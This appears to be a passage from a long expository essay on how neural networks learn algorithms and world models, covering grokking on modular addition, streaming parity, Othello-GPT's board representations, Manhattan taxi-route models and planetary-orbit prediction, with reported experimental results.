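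Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, the number 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10, or about 0.97 before rounding. This is the point at 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits. The scores are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
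| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers score almost as high. The second frequency widens the gap because numbers that are neighbours on one circle are further apart on the other. Widening the gap matters much more for p = 113, where k = 1 alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

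### Tests of the explanation

A circular arrangement would be weak evidence on its own, as the waves in language models' number representations showed. Nanda and colleagues therefore checked each part of the calculation. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward network closely followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

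They also removed frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any of the five made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so whatever else the network was computing slightly hurt its answers. When they instead deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

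These experiments show much more than probes alone could. The formula predicts what the network's parts do, can replace most of them, and explains the network's answers.

### What happens during the delay

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, which shows how well the trigonometric circuit works alone. They also calculated the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed, which shows how well the network can do without the circuit.

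Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the network memorised its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy hardly changed on training pairs or new ones, but removing the five frequencies damaged the answers on the training pairs more and more, because the network was gradually switching to the algorithm. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded, the weights shrank sharply, and accuracy on new pairs rose steeply.

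So the algorithm formed gradually, well before the jump. Presumably the memorised part still added large, arbitrary scores on unseen pairs, which outweighed the right answer until weight decay removed that part. An ordinary test during the middle phase would not have detected the growing algorithm. The two measures can't forecast a jump, though, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses.

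### Why training abandons the memorised answers

The network still had enough capacity to memorise the training answers when it switched to a general algorithm. The 3,831 answers contain about 26,000 bits, and the network has more than 200,000 parameters. It had also already fitted the answers almost perfectly, which seems to leave little reason for the switch.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that training comes to favour the trigonometric circuit over memorisation because the circuit can produce the same scores with smaller weights. The usual training loss never quite reaches zero, and raising the score of the right answer always lowers it a little more. Higher scores generally need larger weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking. If two circuits both fit the data, training gradually strengthens the one that produces a given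 score with smaller weights. Memorisation needs larger weights with every additional example, whereas the weights the trigonometric circuit needs don't depend on the number of examples. The trigonometric circuit therefore has the advantage above some critical amount of data. Generalisation is delayed because the network learns this circuit more slowly than it memorises.

To measure how large the weights must be to memorise data, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels. As expected, the weights needed to reach a given score grew with the number of examples, but they did not grow in networks that relied on the trigonometric circuit.

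The theory also predicted that a network could lose the algorithm if it was trained further on too few examples. The researchers took networks that had learned the whole table and continued training them on a small part of it. Below a critical number of examples, accuracy on the rest of the table collapsed to nearly zero. The remaining examples were still consistent with the algorithm, but memorising so few answers incurred a smaller weight-decay penalty. The critical number did not depend on the strength of weight decay, which fits the theory because stronger decay increases the penalty on both solutions. Near the critical number, a few of 200 runs settled at middling accuracy, including one at 83%.

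This is a concrete case of small weights favouring a compact procedure, a link that Musat's theorem establishes for looped transformers. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues' division run did not use it. But Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularisation. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent also favours solutions with small weights, though more weakly than weight decay does.

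Other accounts emphasise different parts of the process. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, attribute generalisation to well-structured representations of the inputs. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between training and test loss. Large weights can fit the training data but do badly on new data, so a network that starts by fitting its examples with large weights generalises only after those weights slowly shrink. *Omnigrok* produced weaker versions of the effect with images, film reviews and molecules, in a somewhat unusual set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes a race between memorising and generalising whose result depends on the model's size. These accounts seem largely compatible with Varma and colleagues', since a good representation may form slowly and also need only small weights.

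### Why the solution uses waves

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) address how gradient descent finds a trigonometric circuit, which the circuit's efficiency doesn't explain. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, they derive the waves from the training data. In an addition table, increasing a by one moves every answer along by one place. Waves are the patterns that keep their shape under this shift and change only their phase. For a simple two-layer network that starts with small weights, they show that each frequency therefore develops almost independently of the others.

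Each neuron has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the answer. At a given frequency, each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a frequency with a small early lead quickly comes to dominate the neuron. Weight decay eliminates the neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough. This supports Furman's guess that training can reach a program through a series of small improvements, at least where the structure of the data guides training towards that program.

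Wang and colleagues then gave a tenth of the training pairs random answers. The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | wrong |
| 0.0001 | fitted | fitted | right |
| 0.0005 | fitted | ignored | right |
| 0.001 | training failed | training failed | training failed |

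The second row is the most interesting for the wider dispute because the network memorised the random answers and still got almost every new pair right. One network can evidently hold both a general rule and a list of exceptions.

### A law for the length of the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turn the idea of shrinking weights into a formula. Let V be the sum of the squared weights. Up to a constant factor,

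delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V when the training pairs are fitted / V after generalisation)

where γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights, roughly the learning rate times the strength of weight decay. The logarithm appears because weight decay removes a fixed proportion of each weight at every step, so halving V takes equally long whatever its size. These are the average results for three tasks:

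| Task | V when fitted | V after generalisation | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 950 |
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 9,622 | 394 | 3,320 |
| Parity of 3 bits out of 30 | 112 | 220 | 0 |

For addition, weight decay alone shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, and its square by 0.2%. The logarithm of 4,297/307 is 2.64, and dividing that by 0.002 gives 1,320 steps, reasonably close to 950. Across 49 addition runs with different values of p, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers also built a method that forecasts the delay, with an average error of 34.6%, once a network has fitted its training pairs.

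In the parity task the weights grew instead of shrinking, so the law predicts no delay in generalisation. Accuracy on training examples and new examples did rise together in all 15 runs. A network can therefore learn a rule without grokking, so a smooth training curve doesn't show that it has only interpolated.

Multiplication fits less well. Truong and colleagues attribute its longer delay to a larger ratio of weights, but the delay is 3.5 times as long as for addition, while the logarithm of the ratio is only about a fifth larger. They suggest that multiplication tables have a richer structure and need more weight to memorise. This is also doubtful, because Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, apart from the names of the symbols. Something other than the table's structure must therefore account for most of the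 difference in delay.

The law also applies only in a limited range. No network grokked within 15,000 steps when weight decay was 0.01 or less, and none grokked at all when it was 5. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a similarly narrow range when they trained networks on 20% of the pairs modulo 97. With suitable settings for each, transformers and plain feed-forward networks had similar average delays of 50,800 and 45,600 steps. But the delay varied greatly with the random starting weights. Among five otherwise identical two-layer networks, it ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one network had still not generalised after 400,000. A formula that depends on the logarithm of the weights can hardly produce a tenfold spread unless the weights differ enormously.

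### Clocks, pizzas and solutions nobody has identified

Networks that learn the table do not all learn the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on addition modulo 59. They call the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. The Clock must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention makes this easy, because attention weights computed from one number can multiply information about the other.

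When the researchers fixed the attention weights so that they no longer depended on the input, the network found a different method, the Pizza. It averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. This midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum, so the network has to determine which line, or slice of the pizza, it is on. That requires only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. The score for one frequency becomes

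score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The new first factor is small when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. In our example with p = 7, the pair 5 and 4 keeps 90% of its score at k = 1, but the pair 5 and 2 keeps only 22%. At k = 2, the pair 5 and 2 keeps 90%. A network can therefore use a second circle to handle pairs that score poorly on the first.

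When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with only that circle and 91.4% with three circles, while the Clock network got all the sums right with three.

A single Pizza circle is a heuristic, and the network sums the outputs of several, much as the heuristics view describes. But the circles all use the same method at different frequencies, and together they give the correct answer for every entry in the table. This looks more like one algorithm with some redundancy than a collection of unrelated rules, though the distinction between an algorithm and a set of heuristics is less sharp than those terms suggest.

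As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored the influence of attention, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed more attention restored before they switched. All these networks had perfect accuracy, so testing their answers on the addition table could not have distinguished them.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left these networks' methods for later study. Most networks in this large sample had solutions that nobody had worked out, even though modular addition is the best-understood case of a learned algorithm.

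The trigonometric method does appear in a very different kind of network. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, the model had to draw the letter for their sum. The researchers trained it on 90% of the pairs and withheld the rest in both orders, so it could not answer b + a by recalling a + b.

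When every letter had one fixed picture, the model first memorised and then grokked. Its attention layer represented the two numbers as waves at a few frequencies, and the next layer combined them into the products that the trigonometric identities require. When each letter had 256 different pictures, the model did the arithmetic early in the process and used the later steps to refine the image. The model could correct a wrong letter that the researchers inserted early enough, but not one inserted after a certain stage.

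### Beyond a finite table: streaming parity

All of these networks answered held-out questions from the same table they had trained on. Nanda and colleagues' network has 113 symbols for numbers, and each appeared in many training pairs. It has no input for the number 200, so it can't be tested outside the table. Its success is therefore held-out generalisation, even though we know the algorithm behind it.

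Tasks with inputs of any length allow a harder test. In the streaming parity task, a network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones so far is odd. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on this task. These networks read one symbol at a time and apply the same update to their activations after each. One with 100 units, trained on all sequences of up to ten symbols, gave correct answers on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols, the longest they tried.

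To see what the network had learned, the researchers described it as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. Parity needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. They treated each distinct set of activations as a state and recorded which state each new symbol led to.

Early in training, the network developed a separate state for almost every sequence, like a tree that branches at each symbol. This amounts to a lookup table, which doesn't determine what the network should do with an eleventh symbol. Then states began to merge. Once two sequences produce the same activations, the network responds identically to any symbols that follow. When enough states had merged, every further symbol led back to an existing state, and the error on long sequences dropped suddenly at all lengths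 at once.

Van Rossem and Saxe propose an explanation based on continuity for why the states merge, even though the training loss does not measure accuracy on long sequences. Suppose two sequences have similar activations and need the same outputs from then on, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other's activations closer to the first's then brings its output closer to the right answer, so gradient descent can reduce the training loss by merging the two representations. Van Rossem and Saxe's mathematical model of this process does not include weight decay.

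The model predicts that states will merge only if they agree on every continuation in the training data, and all 103,460 merged pairs agreed. It also predicts that merging requires enough data and small enough starting weights. Accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols changed from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary, although the networks on both sides fitted every training sequence. The final automaton still had many redundant states, but a standard procedure for simplifying automata reduced it to the two-state machine.

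Gradient descent struggled with parity in the earlier result but succeeded here, probably because the training set included very short sequences. The network can learn the effect of one or two symbols from these before it has to handle ten.

Van Rossem and Saxe found the same process of merging states in networks trained on randomly generated automata. But this process depends on applying the same update repeatedly, so that a merged state can lead back to an earlier one. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, they found merging in the attention patterns but no clear merging in the hidden activations. Transformers trained on parity handle sequences somewhat longer than those in the training data, but do not generalise to arbitrary lengths.

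## Board games and street maps: whether accurate models track the hidden state

Board games and road networks have far more hidden states than the tables and sequences of the last section, and a list of moves does not show the current state directly. A network trained only on such lists could in principle continue unseen games with legal moves without representing the board, by judging each possible move from patterns in the earlier moves. To find out whether networks represent the hidden state in practice, researchers have trained transformers from scratch on Othello games and on taxi routes through Manhattan.

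### Finding the board inside Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an eight-by-eight board. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it and another of the player's discs trap a straight line of opposing discs between them. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour. Because a disc can change colour many times, the legal moves depend on current colours that a list of moves doesn't include.

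In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares had an arbitrary token, and the network received no information that the squares formed a grid. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a version without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This version could not have memorised such games, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

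They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. According to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell was not impressed at first, because such a probe may be powerful enough to work out the board from a record of the moves alone.

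Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, answered this objection by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, and the probes were right on 99.6% of squares. The earlier linear probes had failed because the players alternate. A direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no single direction represents black. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the new result and could not.

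A probe can get some of that accuracy without tracking flips, since many discs keep the colour they started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the linear probe with a baseline that records who played on each square but ignores flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the activations contain the results of the flips.

The network also uses this information. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, and then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average number of moves wrongly included or left out from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network could not have memorised the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding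 the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

Othello-GPT has a world model by the definition given earlier, but it doesn't rely on that model alone. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler circuits are sufficient by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Changing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board representation and the simpler circuits at the same time. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58, although its top choice is nearly always legal.

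### How the network computes the board

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network works out the board from the list of moves, and found rules tied to particular squares. One neuron activates when a player has just taken A4, on the left edge, and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then shifts the representation towards that player owning B4, C4 and D4. This rule is often right, because a disc on the edge tends to trap others in its row. When it is wrong, the network usually still settles on the correct colours, but in later layers. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners, for example, cannot be legal in the first few moves.

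The researchers thought the network most likely computes the board state with many independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

The network appears to handle the step from the board to the legal moves differently, having learned much of the rule as a long list of cases. A move is legal when a line runs from its empty square through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. The board has 1,036 possible lines of this kind, and Lin and colleagues found neurons in three layers that detected 75.2% of them almost perfectly. I would not call these neurons heuristics, because any such line always makes the move legal, and all 1,036 together are the complete rule.

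Othello-GPT's architecture may force it to rely on many local checks. An ordinary program updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and when it processes a new move it cannot feed the finished board from the previous move back into its early layers. Readers of the post pointed out that even a perfect algorithm would look like a mass of local checks if it were rebuilt to run in so few steps. One reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the checks. If the neurons for different squares were shifted copies of one template, for example, the network would be closer to a parallel algorithm than to a set of unrelated rules.

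Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation by checking up to four conditions in sequence, such as whether C3 is empty. In layer 5, where the rules were clearest, the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The other neurons may still follow rules that need more than four conditions. For example, a line that traps three discs involves five squares.

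To test the rules, Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons that should detect one particular line. They compared positions where that line made a move legal with positions where a different line made the same move legal. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but in most of the first group something else in the network kept the probability from falling that far. They mention one candidate, circuits found by Maar that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not fit the form of such rules.

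### Different rules and scrambled moves

If the board were just a by-product of one game's move statistics, a network trained on two games might develop two unrelated boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this with three variants of Othello:

| Game | What changes |
|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour |
| DelFlank | The starting position is spread out, a move is legal next to any disc of the player's own, and trapped discs disappear |
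| Iago | The rules are those of ordinary Othello, but each square has a different, scrambled token |

They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games, usually ordinary Othello and one variant, with 20 million sequences of each game. All the networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained separate linear probes for the two games in each network.

For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the two probes used almost the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). For DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67. Even so, adding directions from the ordinary Othello probe to the activations during a DelFlank game changed the predicted moves nearly as effectively as adding those from the DelFlank probe. The network therefore represents the board in much the same way for both games,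 despite their different rules.

Iago gave a similarity of 0.03, no higher than for unrelated directions. Chawla and colleagues then found the single rotation in each layer that best aligned one set of directions with the other, after which the similarity was 0.98. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles within a set, so it can bring two sets together only if they have the same shape.

The right baseline for the 0.98 similarity is 0.68, which the same procedure produces for randomly shuffled probes, rather than 0.03. Each probe has only 192 directions, three for each square, while a rotation in 512 dimensions has more than 130,000 adjustable angles, so a rotation can align even unrelated sets of directions fairly well.

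In a second test, the researchers estimated a single rotation from the network's activations in both versions, pooled over all layers. They then gave the network ordinary Othello games it had not seen, rotated its activations partway through, and checked whether it predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's scrambled tokens. The predictions were nearly perfect when the rotation was applied at any layer except the last. Without the rotation, they were far worse than assigning equal probability to every move.

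This is good evidence that the board's internal geometry depends on how the moves relate to each other, not on which tokens stand for them. That was not guaranteed, since networks trained on modular addition sometimes learn different algorithms for the same table. But the similarity before rotation was 0.03, so the two versions use nearly perpendicular directions, and the network seems to hold a separate copy of the same structure for each vocabulary. The rotation also doesn't show that the structure comes from a compact algorithm, because two copies of the same bag of heuristics would line up just as well.

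Many move sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and the network keeps track of both boards. One of its layers writes a signal on the squares where the two boards differ, and a single attention head in the next layer passes this signal to later layers. Chawla and colleagues tested this circuit by measuring how the network divided its probability among moves legal in exactly one of the two games. Ordinary Othello's moves initially received 48% of that probability. Their share rose to 68% when the circuit was pushed towards ordinary Othello and fell to 1% when it was pushed towards NoMidFlip.

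Move sequences that are legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank soon become very rare in DelFlank games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, about 19,500 are still ambiguous in this way at move 5, about 19 at move 10 and at most one after move 12. On longer ambiguous sequences, probes recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only about 67%, although the same DelFlank probe worked well on random DelFlank games. Training had put almost no pressure on the network to track the DelFlank board on these sequences, because it could predict best by treating them as ordinary Othello. A representation can thus be accurate on typical inputs and poor on equally legal inputs where training did not reward accuracy.

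### Testing the state through its continuations

Probes examine a representation that the researcher chose in advance. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that use only the network's output. The tests apply to any world that works as a finite automaton, such as a board game, a street map or the two-state parity machine of the last section.

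A corridor of four rooms shows the idea. We start in room 1, R takes us one room to the right and L one room to the left, and we can't walk through the end walls:

| Room | Legal next move | Legal next two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | RL, RR |
| 2 | L or R | LR, RL, RR |
| 3 | L or R | LL, LR, RL |
| 4 | L | LL, LR |

The histories R and RLR both end in room 2, so the same continuations must be legal after each. The histories R and RR end in rooms 2 and 3, so some continuation must be legal after one and not the other. Both rooms allow L and R, so distinguishing them takes two moves. Of these two rooms, only room 2 allows RR and only room 3 allows LL. The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that in such systems, once states that behave identically are merged, every remaining pair of states has a continuation that is legal from only one of them.

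Testing only whether a model's next move is legal can therefore be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A move is legal in any column that isn't full. A program that picked columns at random, without any information about the board, would choose legally in more than 99% of states.

The first test, compression, takes two histories that reach the same state. It samples 30 continuations that are likely under the network after one history and checks whether the network gives every step in them a probability above 1% after the other. The pair fails if any step falls short. The second test, distinction, takes histories that reach different states and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other.

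The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passes both tests, scoring 0.98 out of 1 for compression and at least 0.99 on both measures of distinction. But Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, which scored 0.00 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its moves with other legal ones, it completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games. Both networks predict mostly legal moves in games like those they were trained on, so measuring only ordinary accuracy would have missed most of this difference.

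### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The street map in the taxi study has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each training sequence gives a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north or southwest. Vafa and colleagues made one training set of shortest routes, one of routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one of random walks. The networks trained on these sets all chose a legal next turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

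The new tests gave much less impressive results. In the last column, a random legal turn replaced the network's own choice 10% of the time:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (share of separating routes recognised) | Valid rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
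| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

Even the random-walk network failed the compression test half the time. When detours replaced 75% of its turns, only 74% of its rides remained valid. This fell to 51% when each detour was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's rides, using real streets wherever possible and adding a new one only when a ride required it. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether random errors could explain this, they added such errors to valid rides at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the real one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map.

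### An accurate map that the network sometimes misuses

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk network and came to almost the opposite conclusion. They averaged the activations at each intersection and used these averages to locate the taxi on new rides. This identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The activations also encoded the streets, since linear probes given the activations and a legal move predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probes' training.

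Next, the researchers changed the activations to represent a different intersection, where a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that was correct for the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used random intersections instead. The network also represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed this representation, the network still made legal turns but became much worse at reaching distant destinations.

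The rides implied an impossible map because the network's representations of intersections overlap. There are more than 4,500 of them, and they lie mostly within 244 dimensions. Normally the signal for the current intersection is much stronger than the rest. When it weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions in the training data meet both conditions, compared with 5.4% in the rides that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map.

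Many mix-ups do no immediate harm because the network is most likely to confuse intersections with similar representations, and intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. In the corridor, confusing rooms 2 and 3 would likewise leave the next move legal. Vafa and others reported a similar grouping in 2025, using a test called the inductive bias probe. The network also uses its recent positions, which often helps it recover its true location before it makes an illegal turn.

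A network can evidently fail the compression test even when it correctly represents two routes as leading to the same place, so the test does not measure what it seemed to. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories that led to the same intersection, and in every pair the activations showed the correct intersection after both histories. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. The failures arose later, when the continuations led into the long, unusual rides on which the network loses track of its position.

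Beckmann and colleagues also added the signal for the taxi's true intersection throughout each ride. The share of long rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, the success rate on their detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains show that much of the network's difficulty is in locating the taxi, and that the rest of the network can use a correct location when it has one. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal is only part of the explanation.

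The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Vafa and colleagues say a network has recovered the world only if it accepts exactly the legal sequences, which the random-walk network does not. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the network contains an accurate map that guides its turns, and it does. A network can therefore have an accurate world model and still behave incorrectly, particularly in situations that were rare in training, so failures in behaviour are poor evidence that it has no world model.

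### Training data and the missing map

The defence of the random-walk network does not apply to the other two. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the network's success rate in their detour test was 0.0%. It still encoded general direction and was excellent at finding shortest routes, so general direction plus partial information about the streets seems to be enough for that task.

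In the taxi networks, as in the two versions of Othello-GPT, training on random behaviour produced a better representation of the state than training on purposeful behaviour. One likely reason is that random sequences reach the same state by many different histories and then continue from it in many ways, so a network that tracks the state predicts them better. Expert games and shortest routes cover far fewer possibilities, and narrower rules can predict them well. But the random training sets were also much larger. There were 20 million random Othello games and about 112,000 expert ones, and 91 million random taxi routes and 2.9 million shortest routes. However, a network trained on 31 million shortest routes with simulated traffic was hardly better than the one trained on 2.9 million, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the taxi networks.

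The training method may also matter. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so predicting the next token does not force it to summarise the past in one compact state, as a recurrent network must. They added a second training task, in which a small helper network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. If the networks learn both tasks perfectly, the internal state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to predicting the future.

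Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one with the extra task and one without. Probes could recover 94.8% of the street connections from the network with the extra task, compared with 81.9% from the other. The extra task raised the compression score only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.56.

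## Planetary orbits: whether accurate prediction means the law was learned

Planetary motion raises a difficulty that a street map does not, because more than one compact theory predicts it. In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, with the sun at one of the two special points inside it called foci. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

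F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet orbiting one star, the two theories predict the same path. A network that predicts orbits accurately might therefore have learned either theory, or neither.

### Accurate orbits and poor forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the taxi-route study, tested this with simulated orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets that did not affect each other. They divided each coordinate, which could extend to 50 times the distance from the Earth to the sun in either direction, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. A hundred steps ahead, its squared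 error was roughly a thousandth of the error from repeating the planet's last known position.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on a small new dataset) to output the force on a planet. They used the eight planets of our solar system and supplied the true force at 1% of the positions. They scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, so the right answer depended only on the direction of the sun and how the planet's distance from it changed. The network's predictions were still poor. A simple comparison method that looked up the two most similar labelled states did well with the same labels, though it received the true state directly.

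In a larger test, the network predicted the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. Vafa and colleagues then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to express the network's predictions in terms of the masses and the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For the comparison method, it found Newton's law every time. They concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

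That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the five samples were drawn at random from one test set, so the network was computing the same function each time. The searches more likely produced unrelated formulas because no short formula fits this function, and each search fitted chance features of its sample. The network was also at a disadvantage because it had to infer the planet's mass from two labelled forces per test system, whereas the comparison method was given the mass. The planet's path was of little use for this, since a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same factor, so its mass hardly affects its path.

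This does not explain the failure on our solar system, where the scaled forces did not depend on mass. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion. The formula for this network's forces was m₁/eʳ, which grows with one mass and shrinks with distance but is not Newton's law.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system. To test for the state more generally, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a network extrapolates from a few examples. In the simplest form of the probe, the researcher gives every possible state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes the network on a small set of inputs, each with the label of its state. The researcher then records the network's outputs for other inputs, and repeats the procedure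 with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.

Two measures summarise the results. *Respecting state* is how often the network gives the same output for two inputs that lead to the same state. *Distinguishing state* is how often it gives different outputs for two that lead to different states. Two random labels differ only half the time, so even a perfect network would give different outputs for only half of the pairs that lead to different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

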